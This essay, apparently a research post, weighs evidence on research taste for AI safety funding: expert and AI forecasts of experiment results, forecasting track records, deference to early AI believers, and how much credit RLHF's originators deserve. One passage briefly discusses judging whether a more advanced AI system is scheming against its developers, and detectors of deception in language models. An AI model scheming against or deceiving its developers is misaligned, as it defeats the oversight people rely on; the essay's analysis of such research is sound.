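In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared experts' opinions of research ideas with the results of carrying them out. Experts had already scored a set of ideas, some from human researchers and some from an AI model. Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to other researchers, who spent about 100 hours on each and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Six of the 43 ideas were about safety.

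Before the work, the AI-written ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The reviewers no longer preferred the AI ideas, and the human ideas may have been better, though the final gap is small enough to be due to chance. Si and colleagues also found that ideas' scores before and after the work were weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, reviewers' ratings of how exciting they were had a moderate negative correlation.

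Experts may still have some foresight despite this result. Both sets of scores are noisy, because reviewers disagree even about finished papers, and noise in either set weakens the correlation. With 43 ideas, the correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.3. But anyone who treats a panel's opinion of a proposal as a measure of its quality must account for this result, since the panelists were experts judging work in their own field.

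### How much of an experiment's result is luck?

In a real project, researchers come up with their own ideas, try them and use the results to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this part of research taste on eight machine learning tasks, including choosing training data and making models resistant to malicious prompts. The person or AI model being tested describes each experiment and a separate AI coding agent carries it out, so programming ability makes little difference. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

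Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as computing time saved. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the AI models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its advantage was mostly in reaching a good result sooner, since its final results were only about 14% better than the best expert's, measured from the score of a deliberately naive solution.

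The interval is wide mainly because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, so eight other tasks could have given a very different average. The comparison also favored the experts, because it matched the model's average over six attempts per task against the best of two or more experts. If three equally skilled experts differ only by luck, the best of them will on average finish 0.85 standard deviations above their mean. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than 2.3.

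To separate skill from luck among the experts, we would compare how much results vary between people on one task with how much they vary between repeated attempts by the same person. Jaffe and Sherburn saw "a large variance in human performance", but each expert made only one attempt at one task, so an expert who did badly may have had poor taste or an unlucky run. The models made six attempts at every task, so the same comparison would be possible for them, but the published plot of the spread pools all eight tasks and therefore includes differences between tasks.

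Jaffe and Sherburn measured luck in single experiments. They repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training, and then asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. Their unit of error is the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Always guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster, who knew the average result of every experiment, would have had an error of at least 0.21 because of randomness in training and scoring. At least a third of the simple method's error was therefore unpredictable. The best models' error was about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21, so a good deal of what might look like luck can be predicted.

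The strongest human experts accounted for luck by using their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignoring any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, which beat the expert baseline on average, rarely repeated experiments in this way. A researcher who skips this step will sometimes spend weeks building on a lucky result.

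### What an imperfect ranking is worth

A researcher who has time to test only one of ten ideas doesn't need to predict exactly how each would turn out. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 changes that AI models had proposed to solutions for eight small machine learning problems. A typical change added a second model and averaged its predictions with the first model's. Five AI models predicted the effect of each change, and Bansal and colleagues compared these predictions with the real results for the 269 changes that had usable data.

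Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with an R² of 0.49. R² is the share of the variance in results that the predictions account for, so predictions with an R² of 0 are useless for ranking ideas and those with an R² of 1 rank them perfectly. In a simple mathematical model, someone who always picks the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest will get about 70% of the gain they would get from picking the best idea.

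To see why, suppose that gains and predictions both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. The correlation between them, r, is the square root of R², or 0.7. An idea whose prediction is z above average then has an average gain of r × z. If there are ten ideas, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The idea with the highest prediction therefore has an average gain of 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08, while the idea that is really best has an average gain of 1.54:

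share of the best idea's gain = (r × 1.54) / 1.54 = r = √R²

The 1.54 cancels, so the answer is 70% for any number of ideas. Because of the square root, even weak foresight is useful. An R² of 0.04 would still yield 20% of the best idea's gain, while picking at random yields none. Open Philanthropy's forecasts had a resolution of 15% of the maximum, a fraction that plays roughly the same role as R². If the same model applied, its staff could have captured about 39% of the available gain by following their own forecasts. The model applies only loosely, because those forecasts were about yes-or-no events, not the value of a grant.

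The model probably overestimates how predictable research is in general. Bansal and colleagues asked the AI models to make half of the changes harmful but still plausible, so that the results would cover a wide range. Telling good ideas from bad ones is easier than ranking ideas that somebody sincerely expects to work. Opus 5.5's R² also varied from 0.39 on one task to 0.94 on another. And when gains are heavy-tailed, a single idea can supply most of the total, so a forecaster's usefulness depends mostly on spotting that idea. On the other hand, each change was run only once, so some of the variance that Opus 5.5 failed to predict was luck.

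Bansal and colleagues also report that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. A good forecaster should do this too, because someone who can foresee only part of a result should shrink the prediction towards the average, as Efron and Morris did with batting averages.

A better check is how much the score rose, on average, for a given predicted improvement, which is the slope of results against predictions. R² (0.49) is the product of this slope and the slope of predictions against results (0.61), so the slope of results against predictions is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. For every point of improvement that Opus 5.5 predicted, the score rose by only 0.8 points on average. By this measure, Opus 5.5 overestimated rather than underestimated the improvements, and the other four models overestimated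 them more.

### How much of taste is information?

People who choose experiments well may simply know the results of more experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this for AI models in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), using 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of new changes, with and without records of earlier ones, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects, where 1 means the order is exactly right and 0 means it is no better than chance.

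Records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the worst of 13 AI models with records (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62). Extra reasoning helped much less. Reasoning for as long as possible raised Opus 5's correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while having the records raised it to 0.89 with only brief reasoning.

Skill means choosing better than others who had the same information, so a good track record may reflect better information rather than skill. A senior researcher at a large AI company has seen thousands of unpublished experiments, many of them failures. Colleagues may credit that person with excellent taste when an outsider with the same records would choose just as well. An employer or funder can still benefit from the researcher's knowledge, but sharing records of experiments, including the failures, would provide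 the same benefit.

Experience also carried over to new settings to some extent. Wang and colleagues tested Opus 5 on five set-ups for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text. For each set-up, they gave it records only from the other four. The average correlation between its predicted rankings and the actual ones rose from 0.63 to 0.73. When it chose three of 16 changes to try, the gap between the best of its three and the best of all 16 shrank by about half.

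But experience can also mislead. In a set-up called Nanochat, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the training algorithm Muon would improve the model, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. The change made the model worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5, without any records, predicted the loss almost exactly.

### Does this skill carry over to choosing a safety agenda?

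A funder could give applicants short tests like these before funding their research agendas. This would make sense only if people who do well on small, measurable tasks also choose better agendas, and nobody has tested that directly.

There are good reasons to expect some connection. Every empirical agenda consists of many experiments, so someone who predicts results well and does not build on lucky ones will waste less time, whatever the agenda. Some safety research also closely resembles the tests. A team trying to beat the best existing detector of deception in language models has a score to improve, as Jaffe and Sherburn's experts did.

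Several AI models took more than one of the tests, which provides some further evidence. Bansal and colleagues ranked five models by how well they predicted results. From best to worst, they were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Jaffe and Sherburn ranked the same five by how well they chose experiments, and the order was identical. If the two abilities were unrelated, the rankings would match by chance one time in 120. Both abilities may simply reflect general ability, but a funder would hope to find a general ability that helps with different kinds of research.

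The pattern breaks down for safety proposals. Seven models took both Jaffe and Sherburn's test and that of Baig and colleagues:

| Model | Computing time saved (best expert = 1) | Agreement with safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 45% |
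| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 54% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.07, which is close to zero. Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models at predicting results, agreed with the safety researchers more than any other model in this table. However, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, which could hide a real relationship. The right-hand column measures agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs could score badly. The result for AI models also may not hold for people.

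A stronger objection to transfer is that choosing an agenda requires judgments that the short tests don't measure. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they do not measure the choice of problem. They also hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the AI models had to work out what counted as progress, as safety researchers usually must. The multiplier fell by about half for both models they tested, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but we would expect it if part of the skill depends on having a clear target.

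*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example of a judgment with no clear target. Researchers often study a model they have deliberately given a flaw, and someone then has to decide how much the experiment reveals about whether a more advanced AI system is scheming against its developers. Human experts disagree about such questions. Their errors can also be correlated across projects, so that results that support one another inspire too much confidence. Nobody gets feedback on these judgments within hours, and perhaps not until the more advanced system exists. The Nanochat example suggests that experience with today's models could also mislead people about systems that have a different starting point.

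Some newer tests try to measure the choice of what to work on. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) focuses on choosing a project's next direction, which it separates from forecasting an outcome. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the research that human communities went on to do, and finds that AI models fall well short of matching it. This again measures agreement with human researchers, on a larger scale, so a model would lose points for avoiding a fashionable dead end.

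*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to checking choices against results. Six AI models read recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments, predicted the results and ranked their own proposals. Separate AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged how valuable each one was. The models' predictions were more accurate than a base rate. Their top-ranked experiments were the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have been, but there was no evidence that they did better than the experiments the models had written down first. The models could therefore predict results to some extent, but they were not clearly able to choose the most valuable experiments. The measure of value was also only the auditors' opinion.

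The evidence gives a funder some reason to use short tests when hiring people to run experiments within an agenda, and much less reason to use them when deciding which agenda to support. Someone could test safety researchers' choices properly by adapting Kanke's design, carrying out both proposals in each pair and having reviewers judge the results without knowing which one the researchers had preferred. By the sample-size formula, distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance takes 153 pairs, or 306 projects. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a project of average length (103 hours). At that rate, the test would cost about $810,000 before computing and reviewers' fees, or 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving is estimated to have given to AI safety in 2025. However, 100 hours would be enough only for a pilot version of each proposal that Baig and colleagues used,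 because those proposals describe four-month projects for two people.

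## Does having been right about AI progress show good judgment about safety research?

A funder might skip testing researchers and instead trust those who saw early how much AI would matter. Two essays from 2026 disagree about how much trust this foresight deserves.

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works at Coefficient Giving, wrote the more admiring one. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He thought of them mainly as supporters of malaria nets and better treatment of farm animals, but most of the people he spoke to wanted to discuss AI. He then wrote an article for the news site Vox, worrying that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from people and animals it could help. At the conference he met Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company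 Anthropic and did much to establish interpretability as a field; Amanda Askell, who is now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, who later founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

Matthews now thinks he was obviously wrong. These people staked their careers on AI becoming very important, and the bet succeeded far beyond his expectations. He therefore trusts their community much more than he used to, though he admits this is a crude rule. When its members predict something that sounds wild, such as 30% annual economic growth, he still thinks it unlikely but no longer dismisses it.

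The other essay compares work on AI to poker and argues that results are weak evidence of skill. On this view, researchers who feel vindicated and those who feel like frauds are both relying on short-term signals that mean little, and neither group can tell when to change direction.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to, because Matthews mostly judges what people believed about AI, while the poker essay is about whether their work will make AI go well. Someone could be excellent at forecasting AI but no better than average at choosing what to do about it.

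### What the early believers got right

The people Matthews met were going against the consensus. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Matthews had assumed that if AI were about to transform society, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for the shock. He now thinks both groups were worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed.

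The belief was much less specific. Matthews describes these people as open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important, would probably improve quickly and had a significant chance of reshaping society. They disagreed about how dangerous it was, and Askell and Shlegeris were not yet working on AI safety full-time. The belief had no date or probability attached, so if AI had stalled, its holders could still have said that the chance had been significant.

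Having been right about AI progress can still count as evidence if we are willing to guess the missing numbers. Suppose the believers gave AI a 30% chance of becoming as important by 2026 as it now is, and sceptics gave it 3%. Because AI did become that important, the odds in favour of the believers' view rise tenfold. A reader who started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the believers understood AI's prospects better would now put it at 53%. So Matthews was right to change his mind about a whole way of thinking.

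He learns much less about individuals from the update. One surge in AI made all their bets come true, so if 100 people made the same bet and the outcomes had a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size would be 1.1 independent bets. The surge also can't help a funder choose between two applicants who both took AI seriously in 2015. Most people who apply for safety grants think AI matters, and the funder needs to know which of them will do useful research.

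Matthews's examples also reflect a selection effect. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met at the conference. The three people he names are now well known, and he might have forgotten them if their careers had gone badly. To find out how often such career bets succeeded, someone would have to start from the list of 2015 attendees and trace those who went into AI, including those who achieved little. The comparison should also include people who bet their careers on other speculative technologies. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where this sort of reasoning went badly wrong.

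His best evidence of forecasting skill is a set of predictions about AI in 2025, made at the end of 2024 by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from the same broad community. Matthews judges the predictions very accurate, apart from a tendency to greatly underestimate AI companies' revenue. They had a deadline, so they could have been proven wrong, unlike a general openness to AI. But they cover a single year, and many probably depended on how fast AI advanced that year.

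### Is research really like poker?

The poker essay's figure of 100,000 hands is about right for poker. Suppose a professional wins an average of 5 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90. Both figures are plausible for online no-limit hold'em. After 100,000 hands, the professional should be 5,000 big blinds ahead. The standard deviation over that many hands is 90 × √1,000, or about 2,850 big blinds, so the professional still has about a 4% chance of being behind.

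The number of results that a test of skill needs depends on how large luck is compared with the edge. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, as before, it is roughly

n = 6.2 × (standard deviation of one result / edge)²

where 6.2 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842. For the poker professional, the ratio is 9 / 0.05 = 180 per hand, which gives about 200,000 hands. A small edge does not produce such a large number by itself. A gambler with a 5% edge on even-money bets has a ratio of 20 and needs only about 2,500 bets.

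In the earlier research examples, it took between 13 and about 800 bets to separate skill from luck. The essay's pessimism may be justified for the rarest successes, at the top of that range, but the figure of 100,000 comes from poker and should not be applied to research.

Poker players also have ways to learn before their results average out. A player who bets everything with an 80% chance of winning can record the 80%, whatever card comes next, which removes some of the luck from the record. Researchers can similarly write down what they expect from an experiment and compare it with the result, often within days. Later they can see whether other teams reproduce the finding.

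The essay argues more convincingly that such feedback may measure the wrong thing. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, brought in young quantitative analysts who tracked casualties, sorties and kill ratios. The figures improved while the United States was losing. Safety researchers who watch benchmark scores could make the same mistake.

Even imperfect feedback can expose bad bets, though. A method that cannot detect deception in today's models will probably fail on more capable ones, even though a method that works today may not keep working. A researcher can therefore have good reason to abandon an agenda without proof that another one is right. The essay's claim that nobody can tell when to change direction is too strong.

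It also relies on Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' forecasts falls towards chance a few years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked the scores behind this claim and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tetlock's 2005 results mostly compared forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts three to five years ahead, and only a few ten-year forecasts had come due. These results are weak evidence about whether anyone in 2015 could have foreseen the AI of 2026.

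### What happens when someone scores old predictions

Muehlhauser tried to learn how accurate forecasts tend to be when they look at least ten years ahead, but old forecasts taught him very little, mainly because people had stated them too vaguely. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

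Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Old studies rarely included a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so a high hit rate might only mean the questions were easy. Nobody seems to have planned to check many of these forecasts, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. People's 2015 beliefs about AI have most of the same defects.

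Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the research group Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their stories rather than for having been right about the future, which avoids the selection effect that weakens Matthews's examples.

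Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and judged whether each prediction had come true. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. For predictions at least 30 years ahead, the results were:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out the ambiguous | Hit rate, counting the ambiguous as wrong | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) right |
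|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

The last column leaves out ambiguous cases. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected cars to hover a foot or two above the ground.

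In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges the three writers' predictions not great but not terrible. Karnofsky is a little more positive. He finds Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and argues that people who forecast advanced AI today have put in far more work than these writers did. He says that even if today's forecasters only match Asimov, a hit rate of about 50% on hard questions is enough to take them seriously.

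That is a reasonable argument for paying attention to a prediction. It is weaker evidence of skill, because nobody knows how often an ordinary thoughtful person would have been right about the same things, and Karnofsky acknowledges making a judgment call. He was also arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a poor record for futurists would have weakened his case.

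Heinlein's record does look different from Asimov's. If the two writers' 11 correct answers had been spread at random over the 38 difficult questions they attempted, Heinlein would have got one or none right only about once in 190 tries. But this calculation assumes that the predictions were independent, and Karnofsky notes that many of Heinlein's were outlandish claims about space travel. If he was wrong about how fast space travel would develop, that one mistake could account for many of his misses. The two writers also answered different questions.

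The scorers also add some noise. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles and score them on Arb's scale. His scores matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had scored.

Karnofsky distinguishes being overconfident from having nothing worthwhile to say. About 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* came true, although Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95% confident in them. At 90% confidence, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25. A reader who took Kahn and Wiener's confidence at face value would have done badly, but could still have found ideas in the book worth preparing for.

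A fairer comparison gives everyone the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* does this for 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall.

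The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the 38 covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Thirty-eight questions is a short test even for someone who answered all of them. By the sample-size formula, it takes about 142 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. Forecasters with equal results on the 38 could therefore still differ in skill, especially on the questions about AI.

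Comparisons of forecasts made at different times quickly become disputed. The institute has also reported that AI systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. According to *The copier line*, the forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving.

### Should people defer to those who were early?

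Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before the 2015 conference, and he later put the chance that it would kill everyone at close to 100%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) accepts that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the risk for longer than anyone else. But it argues that people should give his estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject at length.

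Garfinkel's main evidence is a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making the decisive breakthrough in a basement with little computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

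Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked these examples because they were bad, and that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction. We can't calculate a hit rate from Garfinkel's list or from Matthews's list of people who succeeded, because each writer chose cases that fit his argument, though Garfinkel was only trying to show that the record is mixed.

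The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought that Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. He argued that people who develop new ideas can be expected to have mixed records, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Ngo thinks deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky has been better at finding those than almost anyone. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky can be an unusually original thinker without his probability estimates being unusually reliable.

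Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out that some decisions do depend on the probabilities. He guessed that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. If the chance is that high, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one of every 10,000 possible futures. If the chance is below 50%, the threat from AI reduces the value of preventing the pandemic by less than half. A funder would divide its money between AI and pandemics very differently in these two cases.

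Ngo replied with an example of his own. Imagine an organisation whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are correct. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and then give him 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about double the 10% the funder would have used without deferring to him. Ngo considers a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in such a grant. But a factor of two could easily change the ranking of applications near the funding cutoff, so a funder with a limited budget still has reason to care whether its advisers are calibrated.

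Yudkowsky's early research is more relevant to choosing agendas than any of his forecasts. In the early 2000s his institute worked on Flare, a programming language for building advanced AI, and he wrote detailed designs for an artificial mind. Garfinkel had not studied this work closely, but his impression was that it had not been much use to AI developers. So one of the first people to see how much AI would matter also seems to have made some poor research bets. Olah, by contrast, took AI seriously early and helped create a field that many others joined. These cases show that either outcome is possible, but two cases are too few to show which is more common.

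### From fast progress to useful research

A person who says "I was right about AI" could mean they predicted that AI would advance quickly, that it would be dangerous, or that a particular line of research would make it safer. Past forecasts can be checked most directly on the first prediction. Even there, people who expected rapid improvement in general have a better record than those who confidently described how it would happen.

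Fast progress also makes danger more likely, but only up to a limit. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a 10% chance that very capable AI would arrive within a few decades, and a 20% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. That put the overall risk at 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If very capable AI then arrives, the risk rises to 20%, even though its arrival alone gives no evidence of whether the second estimate was right.

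People still disagree widely about that second estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 170. The groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Since superforecasters and experts had scored equally well on the tournament's near-term questions, past accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate.

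Having been right about AI progress is least informative about whether a particular research agenda will help. People who agree that AI is important and dangerous can disagree completely about what to do. Shah thought that reading a typical set of papers on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) had more than a 50% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say less than 1%. A funder cannot settle this disagreement by deferring to people who took AI seriously early, because those people are on both sides of it. Ngo adds that anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's view of how much AI matters should also consider his view of how much good the funding can do, which Ngo believes is very pessimistic.

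Some of the techniques might also have appeared without the safety community, since AI companies have commercial reasons to understand and control their products. Some critics even argue that early safety advocates helped start the race between AI companies by drawing attention and money to AI. If so, their foresight about AI's importance led them to increase the risk.

Being good at forecasting AI should still count for something in choosing research, because both require an understanding of how AI works and a willingness to abandon mistaken ideas. How much it should count depends on two quantities. The first is w, the share of the variance in forecasting records that comes from skill, which is the weight in the shrinkage formula. The second is ρ, the correlation between skill at forecasting AI and skill at choosing research. If someone's forecasting record is x standard deviations above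 average, and skill and luck follow bell curves, then

expected skill at choosing research = ρ × √w × x

in standard deviations above average. The √w appears because it is the correlation between a forecasting record and the skill behind it. For someone whose record is 2 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 98% of forecasters, the expected skill at choosing research would be:

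| Correlation between the two skills (illustrative) | Short forecasting record (w = 0.2) | Long forecasting record (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 (54th percentile) | 0.18 (57th percentile) |
| 0.3 | 0.27 (61st percentile) | 0.54 (70th percentile) |
| 0.6 | 0.54 (70th percentile) | 1.07 (86th percentile) |

An outstanding forecaster with a short record would therefore be only slightly better than average at choosing research, unless the two skills are closely related. A funder could sensibly use such a record to choose between two otherwise equal applicants, but it would be a mistake to fund the forecaster's agenda over the objections of people who know the research well.

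Nobody has measured ρ for people. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would take about 68 people with scores for both their forecasts and their research bets. The tournament had more than enough forecasters, with 169 participants, but someone would have to find those who chose safety research and score how their choices turned out.

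## When a safety technique works, how much of the credit belongs to the choice?

To score how a research choice turned out, someone has to decide how much of the result to credit to the choice. Suppose a laboratory spends three years on a new way to train chatbots, and every AI company then adopts it. The laboratory may have foreseen this. It may also have been aiming at something else, finished a month before its competitors, or benefited from advances that nobody expected. It helps to ask four questions about any apparent success:

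1. Did the technique work by the criterion its developers set at the start?
2. Did it work for the reason they gave?
3. Would others have found it soon anyway?
4. Did it depend on something they could not foresee, such as much larger models?

Choosing to pursue the technique made less difference if others would soon have found it, even if the choice was wise. If the technique needed a lucky advance elsewhere, the same choice could easily have failed.

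### Training AI with human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method that would work for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, let non-experts do the teaching, scale to large problems and need little feedback. Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017), in *Learning from human preferences*, also gave a safety reason for the method, warning that an AI system may do something dangerous when people write its goal by hand and get it slightly wrong.

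On eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training, in which the system receives its real score. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a lot on most of seven Atari games but never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They gave that feedback themselves, so the backflips don't show that non-experts can teach new behaviour. For most of the standard tasks, though, paid contractors gave the feedback after reading a description of one or two sentences. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36. The project had mostly succeeded by its own criteria, except that nobody yet knew how far the method would scale.

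In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Later in 2022, OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT.

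Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 project, had a more ambitious criterion. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defends the work as a first step. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people cannot always judge the consequences of what an AI system does. He wanted a basic version working so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He thinks the work helped with this, but he is judging his own project, and his claim is much harder to check than the number of backflips.

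### Did human feedback work for the reason given?

The 2017 paper implies that comparisons can teach a system things that demonstrations cannot. If so, RLHF should beat training a model only to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model trained that way, and people preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time.

Christiano nevertheless thinks imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3 successor to imitate the outputs reviewers rated highest, and trained the next one with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences between them. A critic replied in the comments that the important difference might be how often a model says something terrible. The critic's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023 and apparently had not been trained with RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had just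 trained it poorly, and the whole argument relied on guesses about its training. So RLHF probably did work partly for the reason given, but some of the improvement people attribute to it may have been achievable with less effort.

The commercial success of human feedback also depended on better language models. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, tried it on an older type of language model, and the results were not promising enough to scale up. InstructGPT needed the transformer, which came from Google, and generative pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI for reasons that, according to Christiano, had nothing to do with safety.

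Christiano had intended to move to language models from the start, so this was not pure luck. He was worse at predicting when things would work. He planned to finish the first language-model version in early 2018, but it took until 2019, and he says his timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He also expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Someone scoring his bets separately would record a success for human feedback and, so far, something closer to a miss for the research that was supposed to follow it.

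The idea was not new. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. They bet that the approach would work with modern deep learning at a reasonable cost. Christiano recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many safety researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. If he is right, people with much the same information rejected the bet, which is good evidence of skill. But he recalled these opinions after the method had succeeded, and nobody had recorded them at the time.

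### Would companies have done it anyway?

AI companies had a commercial reason to develop something like RLHF, and Christiano agrees that somebody would definitely have done it eventually. He thinks, for example, that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have tried RLHF or something equally good.

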